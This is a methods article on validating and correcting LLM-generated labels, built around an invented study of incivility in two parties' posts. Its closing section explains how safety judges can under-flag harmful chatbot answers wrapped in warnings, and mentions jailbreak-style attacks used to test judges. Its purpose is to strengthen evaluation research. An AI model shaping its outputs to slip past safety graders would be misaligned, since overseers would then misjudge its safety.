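Authors should also calculate every measure on the same items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 models with human verdicts on which of two chatbot answers was better. It reports that 85% raw agreement on one benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. But if the two verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans judged a tie, which may well explain much of the difference between 0.70 and 0.48.

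Imprecise names for error rates also cause confusion. Mei and colleagues checked 50 papers that their LLM filter had rejected, found three that it should have kept, and called this a false negative rate of about 6%. It is a false omission rate, because they divided by the rejected papers rather than by all the papers that qualified. The two rates happen to be close in their case, but in the 400 posts the false omission rate is 3.8% and the false negative rate is 20%.

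With more than two labels, authors can calculate recall and precision for each label and publish the full table of human labels against model labels. The two-party team should also publish the four counts for each party. If each party has 30 of the 60 uncivil posts, a recall of 80% for one party has an interval from 63% to 90%, so comparing the parties requires a larger sample.

### Omitted, misplaced and invented facts

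In extraction, the model can omit a fact, put it in the wrong field, or report one that the document does not contain. Suppose a clinical team checks the dose of one drug in 200 patient records.

| Record | Model's answer | Records |
|---|---|---|
| States the dose | Correct dose | 140 |
| States the dose | Blank | 12 |
| States the dose | Dose of a different drug | 6 |
| States the dose | Miscopied number | 2 |
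| States no dose | Blank | 34 |
| States no dose | A dose | 6 |

The model is right for 174 records, or 87%. Its recall is 140 ÷ 160, or 87.5%, and its precision is 140 ÷ 154, or 91%. The six invented doses are only 3% of all the records, but they are 15% of the records that state no dose. If most records in the full dataset state no dose, the 15% figure matters much more.

A value left blank shrinks the dataset, while a wrong value, such as the dose of another drug, can shift an average without anyone noticing. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, a 2026 study of orthopaedic papers, most faulty answers were partly correct but lacked a detail such as a range. Some, however, assigned a surgical technique to the wrong operation, confusing a patient's first operation with the repeat operation. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for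 data extraction* (2025) reports 92.4% agreement and 5.2% error. Neither figure separates blanks from invented values, but readers can examine the errors in the published data files.

*Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (2025) has a more informative design. It classifies the errors in 173 fields by type and reports whether each answer would be usable with a human as second reviewer. The researchers had used three of its 24 articles to develop the prompt, so the results for those three belong in a separate row.

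Extraction also needs a rule for what counts as a match, for example whether "0.5 g" equals "500 mg". If the team checks ten fields in each of 200 records, the 2,000 answers are not independent, because one badly scanned record can cause errors in all ten of its fields. Resampling whole records gives a more realistic confidence interval than treating every field as a separate case.

### Answers from memory

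A value that a model adds without evidence from the text can still be true. Wang and Song tested whether models label what a text contains or use prior information about the person named in it. For each of 995 public figures, they wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. They also made versions of each text with control names, such as a made-up name or one that shared only the surname. They instructed the models to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" if it lacked the evidence.

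When a text contradicted a model's training data, for example by describing a film star's namesake as a plumber, none of the three models tested ever gave the answer from training. When the text left a detail out, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes filled it in from training. Given only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it recorded her occupation as entertainment. It filled in the occupation this way for 17.0% of famous names, the age bracket for 14.9% and the country for 6.8%, but never did so for made-up names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did this.

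Of the 359 unsupported answers, 354 were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would confirm almost all of them. Human coders who recognise the name may also answer from what they already know instead of from the text, and a random sample will rarely include many nearly empty texts about celebrities. Researchers can detect the problem by adding texts from which they have removed the evidence, so that "cannot determine" is the only correct label.

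The wording of the prompt also matters. A warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project raised the rate for occupations by 8.7 percentage points, and a promised bonus for specific answers raised it by 12.4. A reminder that the person might only share a name with someone famous brought the rate to zero, as did replacing the name with a placeholder. But the reminder also made GPT-5.6 Luna less accurate about gender, even where the text made it clear.

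Wang and Song asked about simple facts, so their rates do not apply to incivility. But the two-party team's posts come from politicians, some of them notorious. If the prompt includes the author's name, the team can label a few hundred posts with and without the name and count how many labels change.

### Scores on a scale

For ratings such as incivility from 1 to 5, percentage agreement treats an error of one point the same as an error of four. If *m* is the model's score and *h* the human score, the mean of *m* − *h* shows whether the model scores too high or too low on average, and the mean of |*m* − *h*| shows the typical size of its errors. Weighted kappa and the ordinal form of Krippendorff's alpha also count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A correlation does not replace these measures, because it would be the same if the model scored every item one point higher.

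Authors should report the mean error at each level of the human scale, because the scores of a model that avoids the extremes can be right on average and still miss most of the difference between two groups. They should also let the model answer "not enough information". When Wang and Song had models rate job applicants' leadership from 1 to 10 using notes that described only their hobbies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 5.00 and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 1.08. These scores mostly reflect each model's default when it lacks relevant information, but in a dataset they would look like real measurements.

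### When a model may stand in for a coder

Error rates do not show whether the model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that compares the model with each human coder in turn. The test needs between 50 and 100 items and at least three coders, so the two-party team would have to hire another assistant.

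1. Set one coder aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining coders gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the coder set aside.
2. Calculate ρᶠ, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that coder, and ρʰ, the share on which the coder does at least as well as the model. Ties count in both.
3. Test whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that humans cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.1 for crowd workers.
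4. Repeat for every coder, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

If the model does better than the first assistant on 10 of 100 posts, worse on 8, and ties on 82, then ρᶠ is 0.92 and ρʰ is 0.90. With ε at 0.15, the *t* statistic is (−0.02 − 0.15) ÷ 0.043, or about −4, so the model wins against this assistant.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt, though results varied within a single task. On images of skin lesions, for example, every model tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape.

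The allowance can be too lenient when one class is rare. If 15% of posts are uncivil and the coders always agree, a program that labels every post civil does worse than a human on only 15% of posts. It would pass the test with 400 posts and the 0.2 allowance for experts. Calderon and colleagues provide a variant for unbalanced labels, which the two-party team would need.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a successor that does not require the same coders to label every item. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a set margin. By default the margin is 10% of the human disagreement, so if the humans have an alpha of 0.70, the mixed panel's alpha may drop to 0.67. Because alpha corrects for chance, a model that labels everything civil is much less likely to pass.

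Of 201 model-dataset pairs, 35% passed with the default prompt. Using each model's best prompt raises this to 47%, but that count is generous because the same items were used to choose the prompt and to test it. In the one dataset with independent correct answers, 8 of the 9 setups at least as accurate as the humans passed, and none of the 36 less accurate setups did.

Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough to decide whether a model can replace human coders, though yes-or-no labels need more. A sample that small is not enough for a useful estimate of the error rate. Among 100 posts, about 15 would be uncivil, and if the model found 12 of them, its recall would be 80%, with an interval from 55% to 93%. A team that runs either test should still publish the four counts. Neither test can detect errors that the model shares with the human coders.

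### If the human labels are unreliable

Some researchers reasonably object that measuring a model's errors against human coders treats human labels as the truth, when they are often wrong. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (2026) cites a review in which single reviewers extracting data from papers made errors in 15% to more than 40% of cases. In its own data, adjudicators corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited, mostly because the reviewers had understood the definition differently.

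Human errors can make a model look worse or better than it is. Suppose 10 of the 60 posts that the assistants marked "uncivil" were actually civil. A perfect model would label those 10 civil, and its measured recall would be 83%. But if the assistants and the model both mistake anger for incivility, their shared errors count as correct labels.

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) corrected errors in the human data by re-examining the original publications and updating the reference standard. This is sensible, but a team that rechecks only the cases where human and model disagree can remove human errors that counted against the model and never find the errors that both made. The two-party team could give a third person all 46 disputed posts mixed with 46 undisputed ones, without revealing who chose which label.

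Low agreement between coders may also mean that the codebook is vague. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified theirs, alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, although two small models did worse with the new version. The first response to poor agreement should therefore be to improve the codebook and label the data again.

Some texts support two readings. In the seven studies where Nakamura's coders were most consistent, models agreed with a given human on about 89% of texts when the other two humans agreed with each other and 66% when they did not. The team can report these two groups of texts separately, along with the model's agreement with each assistant and the assistants' agreement with each other. If the model agrees with each assistant about as often as the assistants agree with each other, there is little reason to blame the model for the remaining disagreements.

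Nakamura and colleagues also propose reporting a range. Suppose that 20 of the 400 posts could reasonably get either label and that 50 of the rest are uncivil. The share of uncivil posts is then between 50 ÷ 400 and 70 ÷ 400, or 12.5% to 17.5%. To extend this to the whole dataset, they use disagreement between several models as a rough sign of ambiguity, and correct it with a random sample that humans have checked. If *Â* is 1 for a post that the models' disagreement marks as ambiguous, *A* is the human verdict, and *S* is 1 for posts in the human sample, the corrected value is

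*Ã* = *Â* + (*S* ÷ Pr(*S* = 1)) × (*A* − *Â*).

The team can also use for this the selection probabilities it recorded. If many posts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to compare the parties.

If human coders agree only as often as they would by guessing, their labels can't serve as a standard for the model. This happened with emotive rhetoric in Nakamura's study, where coders agreed 53% of the time and alpha was −0.02. The coders had no training or trial round, so a trained team might have done better. Omar and colleagues advise against using their own test when human agreement is below 0.2, partly because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. A team whose coders agree this little should publish the agreement figure and not report any accuracy for the model.

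If the disagreement reflects real differences between groups of people, merging their labels discards what the study may be about. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately within each group, or using a stricter version that a model also fails if its labels are more uniform than people's. For cases without a reliable human benchmark, Hansen (2026) proposes checking whether an LLM can reconstruct a passage from its labels with the meaning intact. This may suit detailed annotation of news articles, but nobody could reconstruct a post from the single label "uncivil".

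### Evidence other than agreement

Even perfect agreement with reliable coders shows only that the model reproduces their labels, along with any gaps in the codebook. Desai and colleagues call agreement with an accepted measurement convergent validity and list five other kinds of evidence. The last column gives example checks for the two-party study.

| Kind of validity | Question | Possible check |
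|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Do the labels match an accepted measurement? | The 400 posts |
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Read 50 posts with each label and look at the share for each politician |
| Content | Do the labels cover every part of the concept? | Calculate recall separately for insults, ridicule and threats |
| Discriminant | Do they measure something related instead? | Label posts that are furious about policy but abuse nobody |
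| Predictive | Do they go with outside quantities that they should relate to? | See whether users report "uncivil" posts more often |
| Hypothesis | Do they give results that theory and earlier research lead one to expect? | See whether incivility is higher in posts about opponents than in posts about local events |

These checks can find faults that the 400 posts would not reveal. Desai and colleagues describe LLM-simulated survey answers that exaggerated hostility between political camps. This is a failure of content validity because the answers overrepresented one part of public opinion. As a discriminant check, another study searched a large web archive for the test datasets, because a model that has memorised the answers will match the human answers without measuring anything.

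None of the checks is conclusive. Users may report a post because they dislike the politician, and theory can be wrong about when people are rude. A hypothesis check also must use a relationship other than the one under study. If the paper's main finding is that Party A is less civil, the team cannot use the five-point gap as evidence that its labels are valid.

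## Showing whether the errors change the study's conclusions

From the 400 labelled posts, the two-party team estimated the model's recall at 80% and its specificity at 90% across the whole dataset. But the team wants to compare the parties, and that comparison depends on the model's error rates within each party. Given only the overall figures, the team's finding could be correct or could result entirely from the model's mistakes.

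### A false gap from a model that is 88.5% accurate

Suppose 15% of each party's posts are uncivil, and the model finds 80% of the uncivil posts from both parties. Party A's civil posts are more often angry, so the model wrongly flags 15% of them as uncivil, compared with 5% of Party B's.

| Share of the party's posts | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly uncivil | 15% | 15% |
| Uncivil and flagged | 0.15 × 0.80 = 12% | 0.15 × 0.80 = 12% |
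| Civil but flagged | 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75% | 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25% |
| All flagged posts | 24.75% | 16.25% |
| Correctly labelled | 84.25% | 92.75% |

The labels show a gap of 8.5 percentage points between the parties, although there is no true difference. With 5,000 posts per party, the standard error is 0.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9 to 10.1 and the result is highly statistically significant. Collecting more posts would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. When both parties' posts are combined, the model's recall, specificity and accuracy are exactly the same as in the validation sample.

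This is differential error. If the model had the same recall and specificity for both parties, the measured gap would be

(recall + specificity − 1) × true gap.

If sensitivity and specificity are 0.80 and 0.90, the multiplier is 0.7, so a true gap of 5 points would appear as 3.5. Error rates that are equal across groups can therefore hide a difference between the groups, but they can't create one, and they can reverse its sign only if the model does worse than guessing. Error rates that differ between groups can hide, create or reverse a difference.

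The same reasoning applies to regressions. Camuffo and colleagues draw on the econometric framework that Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) set out in *Large Language Models*, which defines the error Δ as the model's label minus the true value. In a simple regression of the label on a variable *x*, the error shifts the slope by

Cov(*x*, Δ) ÷ Var(*x*).

For two groups, the error in the estimated difference is the difference between their average errors. Party A's share is 9.75 points too high and Party B's is 1.25 points too high, so the estimated difference is off by 8.5 points. Overall accuracy does not appear in the formula. The estimate will also be wrong if the variable is the year, the length of the text or the author's gender and the model's average error changes with it.

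*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulated regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time.

### Correcting a single share

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before LLMs, because diagnostic tests also miss cases and raise false alarms. Their standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, works for any yes-or-no label. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which an item can end up with a positive label. If θ is the true share and *p* is the share the model flags, then

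*p* = recall × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1).

The two-party team's model flagged 20.5% of all posts, so the corrected share is (0.205 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.105 ÷ 0.70, which is 15%.

The team also has to recalculate the confidence interval. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), which applies the estimator to antibody tests, separates the variance into parts for the main sample, the estimate of sensitivity (another name for recall) and the estimate of specificity. Most of the uncertainty here comes from having human labels for only 340 civil and 60 uncivil posts, and very little comes from the 10,000 posts. The 95% interval is about 10.4% to 19.6%.

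That is wider than the 15% plus or minus 3.5 points the team would get by ignoring the model and counting the uncivil posts among the 400. With a random validation sample, Rogan-Gladen is therefore a quick check on the raw share but a poor final estimate. It is more useful when the human labels come from another dataset, or from a set with a deliberately high share of positive cases, because counting those labels would give the wrong share.

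In such cases the researcher has to assume that the error rates carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports this assumption well. A model judged which pairs of items from different reviews were similar, and the researchers used human labels to estimate its sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94). They used these estimates to correct the shares for a set of 65,704 pairs. To get confidence intervals, they repeatedly resampled the papers under review and drew new values for the two error rates. They also disclosed that the labelled set contained no pairs in which humans wrote both reviews, so nobody had tested whether the error rates applied to those pairs.

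The estimator divides by recall plus specificity minus 1, so it becomes unstable when this denominator is close to zero. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting the denominator for each group in a comparison. If it is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the corrected share by ten points.

Using the same error rates for both groups can make a comparison worse. If the two-party team applies its overall recall and specificity to each party, it gets 21.1% for Party A and 8.9% for Party B, which widens the false gap from 8.5 points to 12.1. With each party's own specificity, 0.85 and 0.95, both corrected shares are 15%. Fiedler found this problem in a real comparison of two models' answers to biology questions, graded by a third model. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that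 the worse model was better.

### Correcting a comparison or a regression

For anything beyond a single share, design-based supervised learning (DSL) is more convenient, because it corrects the labels before they enter the analysis. Egami and colleagues developed it for studies in which a model labels every text and humans label a random sample. In its simplest form, it applies to the labels themselves the formula that Nakamura and colleagues use for ambiguity. The corrected value for post *i* is

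*ỹᵢ* = *mᵢ* + (*sᵢ* ÷ *πᵢ*) × (*hᵢ* − *mᵢ*).

Here *mᵢ* is the model's label, *hᵢ* is the human label, *sᵢ* is 1 for posts that humans labelled and 0 for the others, and *πᵢ* is the post's chance of being in the human sample. The researcher then runs the planned analysis on *ỹ* instead of the model's labels.

Suppose the team expands its sample to 400 random posts from each party. Each post then has a 400 ÷ 5,000, or 0.08, chance of being sampled, so each human label has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.08, or 12.5.

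| Post | Model | Humans | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human label | 0 or 1 | – | Same as the model's label |
| Human label, model correct | 0 or 1 | Same | Same as the model's label |
| Human label, wrongly flagged | 1 | 0 | 1 + 12.5 × (0 − 1) = −11.5 |
| Human label, missed | 0 | 1 | 0 + 12.5 × (1 − 0) = 12.5 |

A post's value of −11.5 is meaningful only as part of an average, because each error the assistants find stands for about 12.5 errors in the full dataset.

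In Party A's sample, the assistants find 60 uncivil posts, of which the model missed 12, and 340 civil posts, of which it wrongly flagged 51. The average of *h* − *m* is (12 − 51) ÷ 400, or −9.75 percentage points, which lowers the party's share of uncivil posts from 24.75% to 15%. In Party B's sample, the model missed 12 uncivil posts and wrongly flagged 17 civil ones, so the average is −1.25 points and the share falls from 16.25% to 15%. The corrected gap between the parties is zero, and so is the party coefficient in a logistic regression. A real sample would not match the true rates so exactly, so the corrected gap would usually be somewhat above or below zero.

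In the same year, another group of statisticians published prediction-powered inference, which uses the same idea. For an average, its basic form adds the mean human-minus-model difference in the labelled sample to the mean of the model's labels over the large dataset (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*). In the two-party example, this is the same calculation. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ, where λ = 1 gives the basic form and λ = 0 uses the human sample alone. When the large dataset is much bigger than the sample, the best weight is about Cov(*h*, *m*) ÷ Var(*m*), which is 0.45 for Party A and 0.70 for Party B.

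The full version of DSL gets a similar benefit by replacing *mᵢ* with a prediction of the human label. The statistical model that makes this prediction is fitted to the human sample and can use the LLM's label, the party and anything else known about the post. To avoid predicting a post from its own human label, the researcher divides the data into parts, often five, and predicts each part with a model fitted to the others. Egami and colleagues prove that a bad prediction model does not bias the estimate in large samples and only makes the interval wider.

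| Estimate of the gap between the parties | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 8.5 | 6.9 to 10.1 |
| 800 human labels alone | 0.0 | −4.9 to 4.9 |
| Correction with the model's labels at full weight | 0.0 | −4.6 to 4.6 |
| Correction with the best weight for each party | 0.0 | −3.9 to 3.9 |

### Random sampling and correct human labels

These guarantees depend on how the team chose the posts for human labelling. Every post must have had a known, nonzero chance of being chosen, but the chances can differ. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that hand-coding the most recent or the easiest documents invalidates the correction. If the assistants label only obvious cases, and the model gets all of those right, the correction is zero and the false gap of 8.5 points remains. The sample should also exclude posts that the team used to improve the prompt.

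The human labels also have to be correct, because DSL moves the estimate towards what the humans would have found if they had labelled everything. Suppose the assistants share some of the model's tendency and wrongly mark 5% of Party A's civil posts as uncivil, but none of Party B's. The corrected share for Party A is then 19.25%, and a false gap of 4.25 points remains.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a two-stage correction. Two coders label the random sample, and an expert then rules on a random part of it. The expert's rulings are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. The expert can see more of the posts the coders disagreed on, but also needs to see some they agreed on, since two coders can make the same mistake. In simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with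 using only the expert's rulings, when the coders' labels were informative.

Very small samples of expert labels also cause problems. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested DSL and prediction-powered inference on logistic regressions with four explanatory variables, and used at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable below that. Estimating a single share requires fewer labels. In one test by Egami and colleagues, a model detected misinformation with 78% accuracy, and its uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the corrected confidence intervals contained the true share 96% of the time.

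Egami's team first presented DSL as a correction for labels that serve as the outcome, such as incivility in the two-party study. A researcher who uses a model's incivility labels to explain something else, such as how many votes a post gets, needs a different correction.

### How often uncorrected labels lead to the wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues measured how often the problem in the two-party example occurs by repeating 37 annotation tasks, from 21 datasets, that already had human labels. The 18 models they used produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one part of a dataset than in another. They split the datasets by recorded characteristics, such as the author's gender, or by keywords. For each hypothesis, they ran the same logistic regression with the human labels and with the labels from each configuration.

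The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. GPT-4o's overall rate of 31% gives equal weight to these two kinds of case, so it does not predict the error rate for any particular field.

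Some of these errors are small shifts in the *p* value across the arbitrary threshold of 0.05. If the human labels give a *p* value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, this counts as a false positive in the study. Errors were most common near the threshold, but they remained frequent far from it. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimate of its size was off by about 40% on average.

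High accuracy only partly reduced the risk of wrong conclusions. On one task, a configuration with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. For several models and tasks, the results were also worse than if the same number of errors had been random, as one would expect from differential error. High agreement among the human coders did not predict fewer wrong conclusions.

Baumann's team calls such errors "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intends them. To see how easy deliberate manipulation would be, the team counted the hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt gave a chosen wrong answer. Where the human labels showed no difference, some combination produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. For 68.3% of the real differences, some combination reversed the direction. Having many combinations to try makes this easier, and 18 models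 with at least five prompts each give at least 90. But even when the team allowed only the seven best models, which a referee would have little reason to question, some combination produced a false positive in 69.7% of cases.

The study covered the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and two versions of GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Larger and more capable models made fewer errors, so the 31% probably overstates the risk with the best models of late 2026. However, later experiments with newer models have still found wrong coefficients.

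### A party coefficient that changed sign

In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's study of congressional tweets, all ten LLM configurations, using models including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, reversed the difference in incivility between the parties. The study regressed incivility on the legislator's party, chamber and gender, changing only the source of the labels. The best-performing configuration missed 47% of the uncivil tweets and wrongly flagged 16% of the civil ones, and the worst mislabelled 48% of all tweets. A validation sample would have exposed these problems, so the case mainly shows the risk of skipping validation.

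RoBERTa, a smaller and older kind of language model that the researchers had trained on human-labelled tweets, did get the sign right, and its coefficient was close to the human result without any correction. In the other two datasets, on political threats in news articles and attack advertising in election campaigns, the best LLM configurations also came close, while some others overstated the effect. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera knew which measures were right only because they had human labels for every text.

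They then simulated a researcher who can afford to label only 10 or 20% of the tweets. DSL restored the negative sign for every configuration and brought each estimate to within about 0.02 of the human benchmark, but it also made the intervals much wider. These are the average widths with human labels for 10% of the tweets, on a scale where 1 is a difference of 100 percentage points.

| Estimate of the party difference | Width of the 95% interval |
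|---|---|
| Human labels for every tweet | 0.08 |
| Human labels for 10%, no LLM | 0.25 |
| DSL with the best LLM configuration | 0.30 |
| DSL with the worst LLM configuration | 0.46 |

A researcher with an interval 0.30 wide would miss many real differences between the parties. In the second row, discarding the LLM's labels would have given a more precise estimate, which is a more serious problem for anyone who planned to use an LLM.

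### Whether the model's labels still add anything

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera say that the constant need for a human sample calls the relevance of LLMs into question. Results from Baumann's team are consistent with this concern. Corrections cut false positives to about the rate of a human sample used alone, but the rate of missed real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than when human and uncorrected LLM labels were mixed. With 1,000 human labels and no LLM, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used an LLM. When there were very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model helped.

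Other experiments found a clear benefit from LLM labels. Egami and colleagues had GPT-3 identify bills in Congress about the economy, and DSL reduced the typical error in the coefficients by 14% compared with human labels alone, or by 31% when the prompt included examples. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, used three newer models on three datasets, and DSL with the models' probabilities beat the human labels alone in all nine comparisons.

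Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the labels are used in the correction. Wang and Li asked each model for the probability of every category, then compared corrections that used those probabilities with corrections that used only the most likely label. The table shows the typical error in the coefficients for GPT-5.6 Luna, in percentage points.

| Method | Hate speech (300 human labels) | Protest events (450 human labels) |
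|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Full-weight correction, most likely label | 5.99 | 5.21 |
| Full-weight correction, probabilities | 5.78 | 4.40 |
| DSL with a fitted model, most likely label | 4.86 | 4.26 |
| DSL with a fitted model, probabilities | 4.81 | 4.12 |

Adding the most likely labels at full weight gave worse results than not using the LLM at all. With the same labels, the fitted model, which estimates from the human sample how reliable the labels are, gave better results than not using the LLM. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that their corrected interval is wider than the human-only one whenever the labelling error exceeds the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. That condition applies to labels used at full weight. A fitted or weighted correction can remove most of a useless model's effect on the estimate, so it should rarely do much worse than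 the human sample alone.

There is also a ceiling on the benefit. Chen and colleagues show that, for a single share in a large dataset, the model's labels reduce the number of human labels needed by about *R*², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. For yes-or-no labels it follows from the usual error rates:

*R*² = θ × (recall − *p*)² ÷ [(1 − θ) × *p* × (1 − *p*)].

With 15% of posts uncivil, the formula gives these savings.

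| Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 77% | 11% |
| 80% | 90% | 88.5% | 38% |
| 95% | 98% | 97.6% | 82% |

No correction can beat this limit with the same yes-or-no labels, although probabilities may help because they contain more information. For the gap between the parties, the best-weighted correction gives an estimate as precise as about 1,280 human labels would give alone. The team has 800 human labels, so the model's 10,000 labels add as much precision as about 480 more human labels would. That is useful if an assistant needs several minutes per text, but hardly worth the trouble if the posts are short and the assistants can label 480 in a day. The team can estimate the saving from a pilot sample before paying for the rest.

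Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose combining several models, partly because a researcher cannot know in advance which model will give the narrowest interval. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the human label from the labels of three open-weight models, and use the predicted probability in DSL. When humans had labelled 10% of the tweets, the interval was 23% narrower than with the best single LLM, and at 50% it was 15% narrower. The gains in the other datasets were smaller.

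The ensemble removes the need to choose a model, but its intervals for the tweets were indistinguishable from those of the human sample alone, so the three LLMs added almost no precision. Part of the improvement over single models may also come from fitting the labels to the human sample, which a researcher can do with one model. Comparing one fitted model with three would test this. For researchers with many texts and enough money to label a large training set, the pair prefer to train RoBERTa and use the same human labels for the correction. The average LLM configuration needed human labels for 18.8% of the texts to match the precision that RoBERTa reached with 10%.

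An uncorrected estimate can also be closer to the truth than a corrected one. On the protest data, Wang and Li found smaller typical errors with each model's uncorrected labels than with DSL, because the models' biases happened to be smaller than the random error from having only 450 human labels. Without many more human labels, a researcher cannot tell whether this is true of another study, so the uncorrected estimate is worth reporting but risky to base the conclusion on.

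### What to report

A paper should report both the uncorrected and the corrected estimate, each with its interval, and identify which one the conclusion relies on. The four counts for each party show that the gap came from the model wrongly flagging 51 of 340 civil posts for Party A and 17 of 340 for Party B. If the main variable is continuous, such as the year, the equivalent check is to regress the human label minus the model label on the variables in the main analysis. The paper should also report the correction method and software, the size of the human sample, each text's chance of selection, and whether the model's labels were given full weight.

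The paper or its appendix should also report the results for every configuration the team tried. Below is an invented example for the two-party study.

| Configuration | Registered | Uncorrected gap | Corrected gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, full codebook | Yes | 8.5 | 0.0 (−3.9 to 3.9) |
| Main model, reworded prompt | Yes | 6.8 | 0.2 (−3.8 to 4.2) |
| Open-weight model, full codebook | Yes | 2.1 | −0.4 (−4.5 to 3.7) |
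| Main model, one-line prompt | No, tried during development | 11.3 | 0.5 (−3.9 to 4.9) |

The uncorrected gaps range from 2.1 to 11.3 points, so a researcher could have chosen one to support almost any conclusion. The corrected gaps are close together, partly because they all rely on the same 800 human labels, so they should not count as four independent confirmations. The data do not establish a difference in civility between the parties, and a gap of more than about 4 points is unlikely, but this does not show that the parties are equally civil.

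Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the hypotheses and the rule for choosing a model, along with the prompt, model and planned regression, and then reporting the results from all the registered configurations. The two-party team should add the size of the human sample, how it will draw the sample, the correction method, and which estimate is the main one. If the team plans to combine models, it should also fix the voting and tie-breaking rules, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera advise. It also needs to state what will happen if the provider withdraws a model halfway through.

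Registration limits deliberate or half-conscious selection, but it does not correct the model's errors. A team that registers one prompt and follows its plan exactly will still find the false gap of 8.5 points. The human-labeled sample corrects that error, but a team could still try several corrections and report the one it likes. A referee should therefore ask for both registration and a human-labeled sample. If a study has no human labels, the referee should treat a significant difference between groups as unconfirmed, however small its *p* value.

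## Reporting LLM judges in alignment and safety research

Alignment research studies whether AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and much of it depends on LLM annotation. Researchers collect thousands of answers from a model and have an LLM judge (a second model, also called a grader) mark each one as harmful or harmless, honest or deceptive, a refusal or a compliant answer. The published rate is usually the share of answers with one of these labels. The labels therefore determine the result directly, whereas in the two-party study they were inputs to a regression.

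Suppose a safety team sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to an old and a new version of a chatbot, and each version complies with 100 of them. The old version complies bluntly, and the judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful answers. The new version surrounds its harmful answers with warnings, and the judge flags only 40. If the judge never flags a harmless answer, the published rate falls from 9% to 4%, and the new version looks more than twice as safe when it is no safer. This differential error, here between chatbot versions rather than parties, occurs even though the judge is 94% accurate on the new version's answers.

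In safety work, a judge is especially likely to be used on outputs unlike those it was validated on. A team may validate a judge on ordinary answers and then use it on answers to requests designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Each new model's answers also differ in style, so last year's validation may no longer apply. A judge from the same developer as the tested model, or trained on similar data, may also miss the same faults as that model.

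### Four judges that did little better than guessing

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges under such conditions. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and collected answers from four open-weight models, using plain requests and several known attacks on safeguards. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. That total is the sum of the two batches, 2,370 and 4,272, although the paper's introduction gives it as 6,442.

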